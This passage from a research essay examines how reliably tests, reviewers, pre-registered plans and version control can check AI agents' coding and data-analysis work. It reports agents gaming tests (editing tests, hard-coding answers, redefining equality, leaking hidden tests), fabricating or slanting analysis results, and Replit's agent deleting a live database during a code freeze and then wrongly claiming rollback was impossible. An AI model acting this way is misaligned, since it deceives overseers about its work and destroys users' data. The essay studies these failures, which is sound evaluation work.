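Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a test suite can miss. They gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while the researchers held back tests that combined those features. In a database job, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The written specification required the combinations too, so a sound program would pass both suites. The researchers then compared the two pass rates:

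Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden)

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. On the hidden tests, Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The worst gap was 21 points for jobs whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines. For jobs over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though.

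Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. Some agents clearly did this. One wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table. But weaker models had larger gaps, as one would also expect if they had tried to build the full system and failed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs than that agents deliberately game the tests.

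### Test results and maintainers' judgement

In August 2025, METR compared automatic scores with human judgement on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that accompanied the original human fix. It passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

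Four of the 15 changes had passed all the tests. The core function was still wrong in one, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve the issues, so the agent's work was useful but incomplete. The study covered few cases and one model, which is now old, so its results only suggest that passing tests overstates how much work is finished.

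In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. To measure how consistent such reviews are, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34%, for example, to 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

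Some of these changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first group contains faults that customers would notice soon. Badly written code may charge everyone correctly for years, but it makes the next repair harder. The headline figure therefore overstates how often code that passes its tests produces wrong results.

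METR also notes that the agents had one attempt each and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

### Correct work that tests reject

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the 138. This share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected problems that models often failed. The flawed problems it found, about 82, make up 16% of the full set.

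In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool recognise type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

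Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, but its reasoning on one of them included a parameter name recalled from the project's later release notes, so passing that test was partly a sign of memory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249 in a separate review. The audit counted tests that were too weak as well as those that were too strict. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for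 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least a third of the broken ones must have counted as solved. The flaws may therefore raise or lower scores, and adding a fixed amount to every model's result would not correct for them.

In METR's follow-up, maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected change on only one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first audit, in which OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had done so. An agent may fail an unfair test with a patch that is also wrong. METR's sample was small, so wrongful rejections may be more common than METR found.

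Companies can avoid some of these wrong rejections in ordinary work, because the agent can usually read the tests and see which function name they call. A wrongly rejected change is also less dangerous than a missed fault, since the developer sees the failure and can investigate. The danger grows if the agent alters correct code to make a faulty test pass.

### Agents that satisfy the test instead of the request

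An agent could make the billing test pass by deleting it, or by adding a line that returns $7.57 whenever the price is $10.10. Either trick leaves every other half-cent charge wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat in such ways by giving them tests that no honest solution could pass. They took problems from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version altered a single expected result, and the other added a second test that required a different result for the same input. Because the agents were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, any pass counted as cheating.

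GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the realistic repository problems with one altered result, and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, its rate was only 2.9%. The agents used four methods:

- editing the tests
- writing special code for the tested inputs
- redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded
- counting how often a test had called the function, and returning a different answer each time

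Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 used all four methods.

The instructions made a large difference on the short problems. When told to implement the function, pass all the tests and not modify them, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the short problems with contradictory tests. Under the strict instructions, it cheated on 1%. The effect was smaller on the repository problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. Letting agents end the job by submitting a flag for human help worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Stopping when blocked is part of moderate alignment, and these results suggest that some agents fail to stop mainly when the harness gives them no clear way to do so.

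Agents game ordinary tests as well as artificial, contradictory ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

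| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure is the standard method, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The cheating rate also depends on how the task is worded and how much cheating the evaluators catch. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this made the cheating easy to detect. A later model with fewer detected cases might be more honest or just better at hiding its cheating.

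Other recent measurements suggest that gaming remains common but varies with the model and its instructions. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 45.0% without the prompt and 37.5% with it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, AISI attributes the differences substantially to how developers train a model, not only to its ability. A more capable model will therefore not necessarily game tests more or less than a weaker one.

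These rates are hard to compare because researchers define gaming differently. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts tampering with tests as one kind of gaming, and gives the example of an agent that added a separate test file despite a rule against changing tests. That broke the rule, but it is much less serious than deleting a failing test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures gaming more objectively by planting solutions and held-out tests in the agent's environment and logging every attempt to open them. This shows that an agent looked, but not whether it used what it found.

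### Hidden tests, formal proofs and independent reviewers

Defenders of checkability can reply that better checks would remove these faults. Hidden tests help against gaming because an agent cannot write special code for inputs it has never seen. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also reduced success on the original, solvable problems. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved more of that success, but agents could still write special code for the test inputs.

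Hiding tests does much less to reduce the number of faults they miss. Both of METR's mergeability studies used tests the agents could not see, and many of the changes that passed were still not mergeable. Hiding tests can also cause more correct code to be rejected, since the agent can't discover an arbitrary function name that the tests require. The tests also have to stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information through its submissions, and The Decoder reports that some models copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories.

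A formal proof is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check, that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For the billing function, let *a* be the exact amount in cents and *c* the charge, a whole number of cents. The company's rounding rule is then

*a* − ½ ≤ *c* < *a* + ½

For the $10.25 item, *a* is 768.75, so *c* must be at least 768.25. The agent's code charges 768, which breaks the rule, so no valid proof of the code could exist. Requiring a proof would therefore catch the error that the three tests missed. But a proof cannot show that the company chose the right rule. If its contracts require rounding once per invoice and the program rounds every item, each charge could be provably correct and the total still wrong.

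Proofs are most practical for small components with exact rules, such as rounding, sorting or encryption. For the billing function, an easier check may be nearly as good. A computer could try every price up to $1,000 with every whole-percent discount, about ten million cases, and compare each charge with the rule. Neither method can establish that an invoice page is clear, because nobody can specify clarity exactly.

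Independent reviewers can judge such qualities and notice when a specification is wrong, if there are few enough changes to read properly. Their decisions are inconsistent, though, as the 68% acceptance rate for merged human work shows. AI reviewers can read more but do worst on realistic code. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems and only 42% to 65% on the repository problems.

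Together, these checks work best when someone other than the agent can state the right answer exactly and the agent has no access to the checks. They work less well on large new systems, where faults arise from combinations of features, and they offer little for data analysis that has no tests. The size of a job is a poor guide to how easy it is to check. Rewriting the whole billing service in another programming language may be easier to check than the two-line fix, because the developer can run any invoice through the old service to get the expected charge. The two-line fix is meant to change some charges, so someone has to know which ones should change.

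## Analytic choices that cannot be checked from the result

Data analysis is the other standard example of a bounded task. An agent receives a dataset and a question, works in a sandbox that may not need network access, and returns a conclusion that other people will act on. The agent is easier to confine than in the billing job, but its work is harder to check because usually nobody can state the right answer in advance, the way a developer can for a rounding function.

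### From a customer file to a conclusion

Suppose the billing company wants to know whether discounts keep customers from leaving. A manager gives an agent a file of last year's customers and asks whether those with a discount cancelled less often. The agent says they did, and the company extends its discounts for another year. To answer, the agent had to make several choices that the question left open.

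| Choice | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Keep every customer | Drop trial users | Drop trial users and anyone who joined this year |
| Missing values | Drop customers with gaps | Fill each gap with the average | Estimate each gap from the customer's other details |
| Meaning of "cancelled" | The customer closed the account | The customer paid nothing for 60 days | Either |
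| Model | Compare two averages | Adjust for company size | Adjust for size and years as a customer |
| Subgroup | All customers | Small companies | Large companies |

An experienced analyst could defend any of these options. Trial users never paid, which is a reason to drop them, but the company may have used discounts to win them over, which is a reason to keep them. Five choices with three options each give

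3⁵ = 243

different analyses, and the agent's report normally contains only one or a few of them.

The agent also chooses when to stop. If its first analysis shows no difference, it may look for a mistake and try another definition of cancelling. If the first analysis shows that discounts work, it may write the report straight away. Each decision is reasonable, but together they mean that only unexpected results get checked again. The final script doesn't show this unless the agent keeps its earlier attempts.

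Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that the comparison with programming fails here. A failed test rules out one version of a program, so repeated attempts eliminate wrong versions, but an agent that tries another model on the same data adds another plausible answer without ruling any out. They slightly overstate the difference, because tests miss faults and an analyst can catch some mistakes by comparing totals with the company's accounts. But the manager cannot use such checks to decide which of the 243 analyses to believe.

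### Findings that arise by chance

Analysts commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong less than 5% of the time. This limits false alarms for one test but not for a series of tests. With 20 independent tests and no real effect anywhere, the probability of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. The formula does not apply directly to the 243 analyses of the customer file, which overlap because they use mostly the same customers. If discounts had no effect, about 12 of the 243 (5%) would still be significant on average. They would tend to come in clusters, with none in one year's file and dozens in another's.

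In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and reported that more educated people had fewer monthly leisure activities. The p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance, was 0.019. That would be fairly good evidence from a single planned test, but in 20 independent tests with no real patterns, at least one result this strong would turn up about 32% of the time. Claude Code did mention that it had searched all the pairs, so a careful reader could discount the finding, but someone who saw only the headline would not know to do so.

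### Human teams with the same data

Human analysts also disagree when they start from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89, where 1 means no difference) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables (characteristics an analyst holds constant when comparing players). The teams also reviewed one another's methods before the final reports, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the spread.

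In 2022, a project led by Breznau gave 73 teams the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive, and that only eight of 72 teams concluded that the hypothesis was supported. The share of a team's tests that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions, so teams with similar results could draw different conclusions from them.

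In 2024, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses about a market's quality. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the spread between the teams' results was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any one analysis. If those two uncertainties are equal and independent, the real margin of error is about 1.4 times (√2) the one a single team would report. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a 2020 project by Botvinik-Nezer and others that documented similar disagreement among many teams analysing a single set of brain scans.

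### AI analysts with neutral instructions

Gao and Xiao repeated the finance exercise with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone on ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks large American companies. For the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of that variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. For market efficiency, the choice between a signed and an absolute version of one measure changed the typical estimate from −0.6% to +1.6% a year.

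The agents tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams, and agents on the same model tended to favour the same measures. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study took roughly 27 person-years.

Agents also resemble people in how often they reach a given conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code (on Opus 4.7) and Codex (on GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the immigration data. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in two runs and Codex in three, close to the human rate of eight in 72. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that, on the football data, 86% of agents' analyses and 76% of human ones concluded that referees were biased. The agents' answers clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human answers were more evenly spread. Both datasets are well known, so the models may have learned about the published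 results in training.

### Instructions that ask for a result

Bertran and colleagues tested how far the wording of a request can shift the answer. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025, two of Anthropic's Claude models and two Qwen models. The three datasets were the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and an American election survey. The researchers specified which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree just by measuring different things. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Others told the agent to look for support for it, and the most extreme encouraged p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

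The share of agents that found support for the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme prompt than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 57% of runs under the most extreme prompt, compared with 23% under the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models used as analysts, so it may have missed some of the same problems they did.

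Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agent's conclusion can change even when its estimates barely change. They repeated their experiment with two other prompts, one that gave the agent a belief about immigration and one that told it to choose the results closest to the hypothesis.

| Instruction | Claude Code runs that found support | Codex runs that found support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
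| Believe that immigration reduces support | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select results that fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Under the last instruction, the share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be noise. The main change was in how it reached a verdict from the estimates. In half of the neutral runs, its conclusion quoted a rule set beforehand, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. It did so in only two of the 20 later runs. In one later run, it decided after seeing its results that 16 of 18 effects in the right direction amounted to support. Codex changed much less, so agents differ in how they respond to such an instruction.

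In a small demonstration by Fa and Culjak, two agents' conclusions also differed more than their estimates. One agent was told to find a link between vitamin D and depression in an American health survey, and the other to find none. The first reported that each extra 10 units of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire. The second reported no evidence of a link, but its 95% confidence interval, on the same scale, ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect a link that small, so it did not show that there was none.

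The correct answer is rarely known with real data, so Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated hospital prices with a known rise after a merger. They gave the data to 14 models and collected 2,160 responses, half of them on a version relabelled as retail data. Neutral prompts asked the model to determine the effect, while others began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, often lowered their estimates most when the user wanted to show no effect. The study may exaggerate this pattern because it measures the fall as a share of the neutral estimate. The true effect was small, so the same fall is a larger share of an accurate estimate than of a large overestimate.

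Moderate alignment does not solve this problem. An agent asked to show that discounts work could follow the instruction, stay within the file and report every number truthfully, yet still mislead the company. To avoid this, it would have to recognise that the manager needs an accurate answer more than evidence in favour of discounts, and the definition of moderate alignment does not include that kind of judgement.

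### What re-running the code exposes

A careful manager might ask a colleague to run the agent's code again. Whether this helps depends on what is wrong with the conclusion.

| Problem | Example in the discount analysis | Does re-running the code expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The code treats a blank cancellation date as a cancellation | Rarely, because the same code repeats the mistake |
| Fabrication | The report gives a figure that no code produced | Usually, if the colleague starts from the original file |
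| Slanted choice | The agent tries 30 analyses and reports the one most favourable to discounts | No |
| Legitimate disagreement | Another analyst would count unpaid accounts as cancelled | No |

In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw agents write confident reports with entirely invented results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents that had correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis. When a prompt told them to select results close to the original paper's, they produced plausible but wrong output, filling the gaps with the paper's numbers. Codex's overall accuracy score nevertheless rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, so a better score can coincide with more fabrication. Re-running the code would not reveal a made-up figure that the agent had typed into the script.

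In work by human researchers, a result can be reproduced successfully and still not hold under a different analysis. Brodeur et al. (2026) computationally reproduced more than 85% of published claims. When they varied the analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. Gao and Xiao used a team of agents to reproduce the original estimates in all ten published papers they examined. In two of the papers, the published result lost significance under every alternative analysis that the agents judged valid.

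Slanted analytic choices are the hardest problem to prove, because a slanted analyst and an honest one can submit identical code. Allen and Peterson note that people accused of slanting their work often say they made an honest mistake or followed standard practice. A log of every analysis the agent ran helps, but it doesn't cover options the model considered but didn't run. With an agent, the company can also repeat the job many times with differently worded requests. Claude Code's shift from 10% to 90% support is clear evidence of slant, although no single run would have proved it.

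### Plans written before the analysis

A pre-specified plan settles the choices before the analyst sees any results. For the discount question, it would fix which customers to include, what counts as cancelling, how to compare the groups and what result would count as a yes. This replaces the 243 possible analyses with one main analysis and makes any later change visible. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the football study, the AI analysts' estimates clustered around that team's result.

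The company shouldn't rely on the agent to write the rule for what counts as support. None of Codex's 20 plans under the neutral prompt contained an explicit rule. When instructed to select fitting results, Claude Code wrote 12 of its 20 plans without one, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended in a finding of support. The manager could write the rule, and the harness could withhold the data until it has a saved copy of the plan.

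A plan can still be wrong, and an agent that knows the desired answer may slant it. Users can also adjust prompts and settings until a model returns what they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to an analysis before the next model is available, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model first.

### Analysis across all reasonable choices

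In a multiverse analysis, a computer runs every reasonable combination of choices and shows how the answer varies. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the football study recommended this method to researchers who cannot recruit dozens of teams. Agents have made such analyses cheap. In the system that Gao and Xiao built, one agent lists the possible choices for a published paper, another discards invalid options, a third runs the rest and a fourth reviews the code. The system ran 1,755 estimates for ten papers, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. Five of the papers included an explicit claim of robustness that did not hold up in their own data.

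If discounts appear to work in 200 of the 243 analyses, it would be a mistake to conclude that there is an 82% chance that they work. The analyses are not a random sample, and adding a dozen near-copies of one would change the percentage. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes asking Claude Code for a multiverse analysis of an earlier Hullman paper, and it summarised the results in this way. The objection also applies to the percentages that Gao and Xiao report, but they also name the choice that decides each result, which is more useful. If discounts seem to work only when unpaid accounts do not count as cancelled, the manager can consider which definition suits the company.

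Findings about analytic choices also depend on who lists the choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from AI analysts' work in Bertran's study did not fit the researchers' fixed list of categories. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used one run per paper and a single agent to judge the options, and acknowledges that other agents might have produced different lists and ratings.

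### Blinding and independent reanalysis

Blinding keeps the analyst from seeing which choices favour which answer. The company could shuffle the discount labels among the customers while the agent cleans the file and selects a method, then restore the real labels for the final run. Gao and Xiao's system similarly judges whether each option is valid before any estimate exists. A sandbox suits blinding well because it can keep the real labels out of the agent's reach.

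Blinding fails if the model already knows the answer. Some of Bertran's pilot agents recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. The finance study could not distinguish an agent that remembered a paper from one that analysed the data afresh. A private customer file mostly avoids this problem. But if the prompt reveals what the manager hopes to find, the agent may still guess which options will produce that result.

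In an independent reanalysis, another analyst starts from the original data and writes new code. This can expose errors that a re-run repeats, because the second analyst is unlikely to make the same mistake. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents re-implement the analyses in 48 social science papers. Estimates from the three best agents matched the direction of the original estimates more than 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two agents could reach different conclusions about the same task, and recommends running any analysis by a language model many times.

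Agreement between agents is weaker evidence if they share a model or see one another's work. In the finance experiment, written peer review by other AI agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. The spread shrank sharply after the agents read the five top-rated reports, but largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without isolation, some agents found and copied other agents' output. The company would therefore learn more from a few isolated agents on different models, all given a neutral prompt, than from many copies of one agent.

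The company could also collect better evidence by offering discounts to randomly chosen customers and counting how many leave. Random assignment would remove most of the need to adjust for differences between customers, but many other choices would remain. In Bertran's study, prompting had its largest effect, the 66-point gap, on data from a randomised trial. The manager would still need to define cancelling and decide what counts as success before the agent opens the file.

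## Version control and rollback

Tests and reviewers miss some faults, so bounded work also depends on people being able to undo mistakes they have already accepted. Version control gives software developers an unusually good way to do this, because it keeps every committed version of their code. In the billing job, though, the repository holds only the code, so version control cannot restore the invoices or the database, or undo anything the agent has sent elsewhere.

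### Snapshots, branches and merges

Git, the most widely used version-control program, saves each commit as a snapshot of every file it tracks. The commit also contains a message, the author's name and the previous commit's identifier. Git stores an unchanged file only once, so a project can keep thousands of commits without using much disk space.

A branch is a name that points to one commit. When the billing agent starts work, the harness can create a branch called "fix-rounding" at the same commit as the main branch. Each commit the agent makes moves "fix-rounding" forward and leaves the main branch where it was.

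To merge the two branches, Git finds the last commit they share, works out what changed on each side since then and combines the changes. If both sides changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and someone has to choose between the two versions.

If the developer rejects the agent's work, the main branch doesn't need to be restored because it never changed. The developer deletes the agent's branch and loses only the computing cost and the time spent reading the work. A branch on a public server is less safe because other people can copy it before it is deleted. In one case covered later, people had already used the contents of a closed pull request.

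Work is harder to undo after a merge. The developer can revert the commit, which adds a new commit with the opposite changes, but code written in the meantime may rely on the old one. After deployment, the company also has to put the earlier version back into service, and it can't take back the invoices it has already sent. Faults that surface long after release are even harder to undo, and a later section covers them.

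### Why reversibility might matter more than character

Companies have long let new employees write code without knowing much about their character. A newcomer works on a branch, a colleague reviews it, and the company can revert whatever turns out badly. Defenders of bounded tasks can argue that an agent needs no more trust than this, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a harmful change occurs with probability *p*, undoing it costs *r*, permanent damage costs *d*, and the undo works with probability *q*. The expected loss per job is

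*p* × [*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *d*]

On an unmerged branch, undoing an agent's mistake almost always works and might take ten minutes of the developer's time. An agent that is wrong half the time would therefore take up an average of five minutes per job. For a live database, suppose permanent loss would cost $1,000,000, the agent deletes the database in one job in a thousand, and the backup works nine times in ten. Ignoring the small cost of the restore, the expected loss is $100 per job. A backup that works 99 times in 100 reduces this to $10, the same improvement as making the agent ten times more reliable. The company can also test its backup right away, but nobody has a comparable test of an agent's character.

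The calculation assumes that someone notices the harm and that *q* does not depend on the agent. But an agent that meant to do lasting damage could delete the backup first. An agent could also destroy the backup by accident if the same command reaches both the backup and the original, so *q* depends heavily on how the company has arranged its records.

### Three conditions for a true undo

An undo returns everything to its earlier state only if three conditions hold:

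1. Some system recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent could not alter or delete that record.
3. Nobody acted on the change before the undo.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a similar list, but its second condition is that the person or agent undoing a change can do so without anyone else's help, whereas the second condition here is that the record survives. A company needs both, because even if a backup survives the agent's actions, the company may have to wait if only the cloud provider can restore it.

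*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Git misses files outside the repository and files the developer has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. Git also misses uncommitted work. It keeps its history in an ordinary folder called ".git", which the agent can delete along with the code. A copy on a server protects the history if the agent's credential does not let it rewrite that copy.

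The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because an undo can succeed and still destroy somebody's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, then changed a different paragraph and restored the whole file from a saved copy. This erased the later change in all four versions of the test. They also tried a merge that compared the saved copy with both edits. It removed the program's edit and kept the later one. When the two edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

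The same thing happened in Git. After a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's, a command to go back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. Waghmare and Sufi chose these situations to probe particular weaknesses, so the tests show how an undo can go wrong but not how often.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible effects

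The billing job has three kinds of effects. People can undo a restorable effect completely, leaving everything exactly as it was before. They can make up for a compensable effect at a known and acceptable cost, although traces of it remain. They can do neither with an irreversible effect.

| Effect | Class | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on the agent's branch | Restorable | Delete the branch |
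| The merged library upgrade | Restorable until other code relies on it | Revert the commit and reinstall the old version |
| A wrong charge on a customer's invoice | Compensable | Refund the difference |
| A database password sent to an outside server | Irreversible | Replace the password, which only prevents further use |
| Customer records copied with that password | Irreversible | Warn the customers |

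*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces compensation to the saga pattern of 1987, which organises long database operations so that each step has a matching step to counteract its effects. SagaLLM, described in *POLAR* (2026), applies this pattern to agents. It works out the compensating actions while planning a job and runs them in reverse order if a step fails.

Compensating actions can go wrong too. An agent might refund a customer twice, for example, if it loses the connection before the first confirmation arrives and the harness restores it to a point before the refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the server treats as a new one.

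Tools are also hard to classify in advance. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers into five classes, adding one for tools that change nothing and one for effects that take outside help or unlimited effort to repair. In their draft ratings, 115 of the 203 tools that change something were irreversible and only 31 were restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and agreed with the draft on 75 of 148 ratings, and on just one of the 31 restorable tools. Most of the changes moved tools towards the irreversible end.

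Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after seeing an AI's suggestions, so neither set is a reliable count. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could undo it. Both depend on the company using the tool, so a label on the tool alone cannot settle the question.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. SaaStr also says that the development and live versions of the app shared this database, which Lemkin had not expected.

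The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. SaaStr says these included eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports Lemkin's remark about the warnings alongside a different fault, a database of 4,000 invented people, so it is unclear how many concerned the freeze. Fortune reported that the agent later said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. As with PocketOS, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

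The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote on 19 July that it had worked. The Stack noted that Replit's published guide already said rollbacks included database changes. SaaStr describes the agent's answer as a lie but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made the answer up. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

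The accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who did it. Fortune says Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company, as quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"), credits Replit. None of them compares the restored records with the originals, so the claim of a full recovery is based on Lemkin's satisfaction with the result.

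All three conditions seem to have held. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, keeps a history of every data change, typically for up to seven days. Each Replit checkpoint pairs a Git commit with a moment in that history. The agent could delete the records but apparently not the provider's history of them. Lemkin also noticed the deletion quickly, while the app was still being built, so the rollback probably erased little later work. If he had noticed two weeks later, the history might have expired.

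Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and keeping the agent in development by default. According to its current guide, *Data recovery*, Replit offers 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan. *Data recovery* warns that restoring a database does not restore the app's code, or the reverse. A customer who rolls back only one may end up with a program that expects a table the database no longer has.

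### The Terraform deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The courses already ran there, managed by Terraform, a program that creates cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real systems it manages. Its "destroy" command deletes every system on that list.

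Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes a series of small mistakes:

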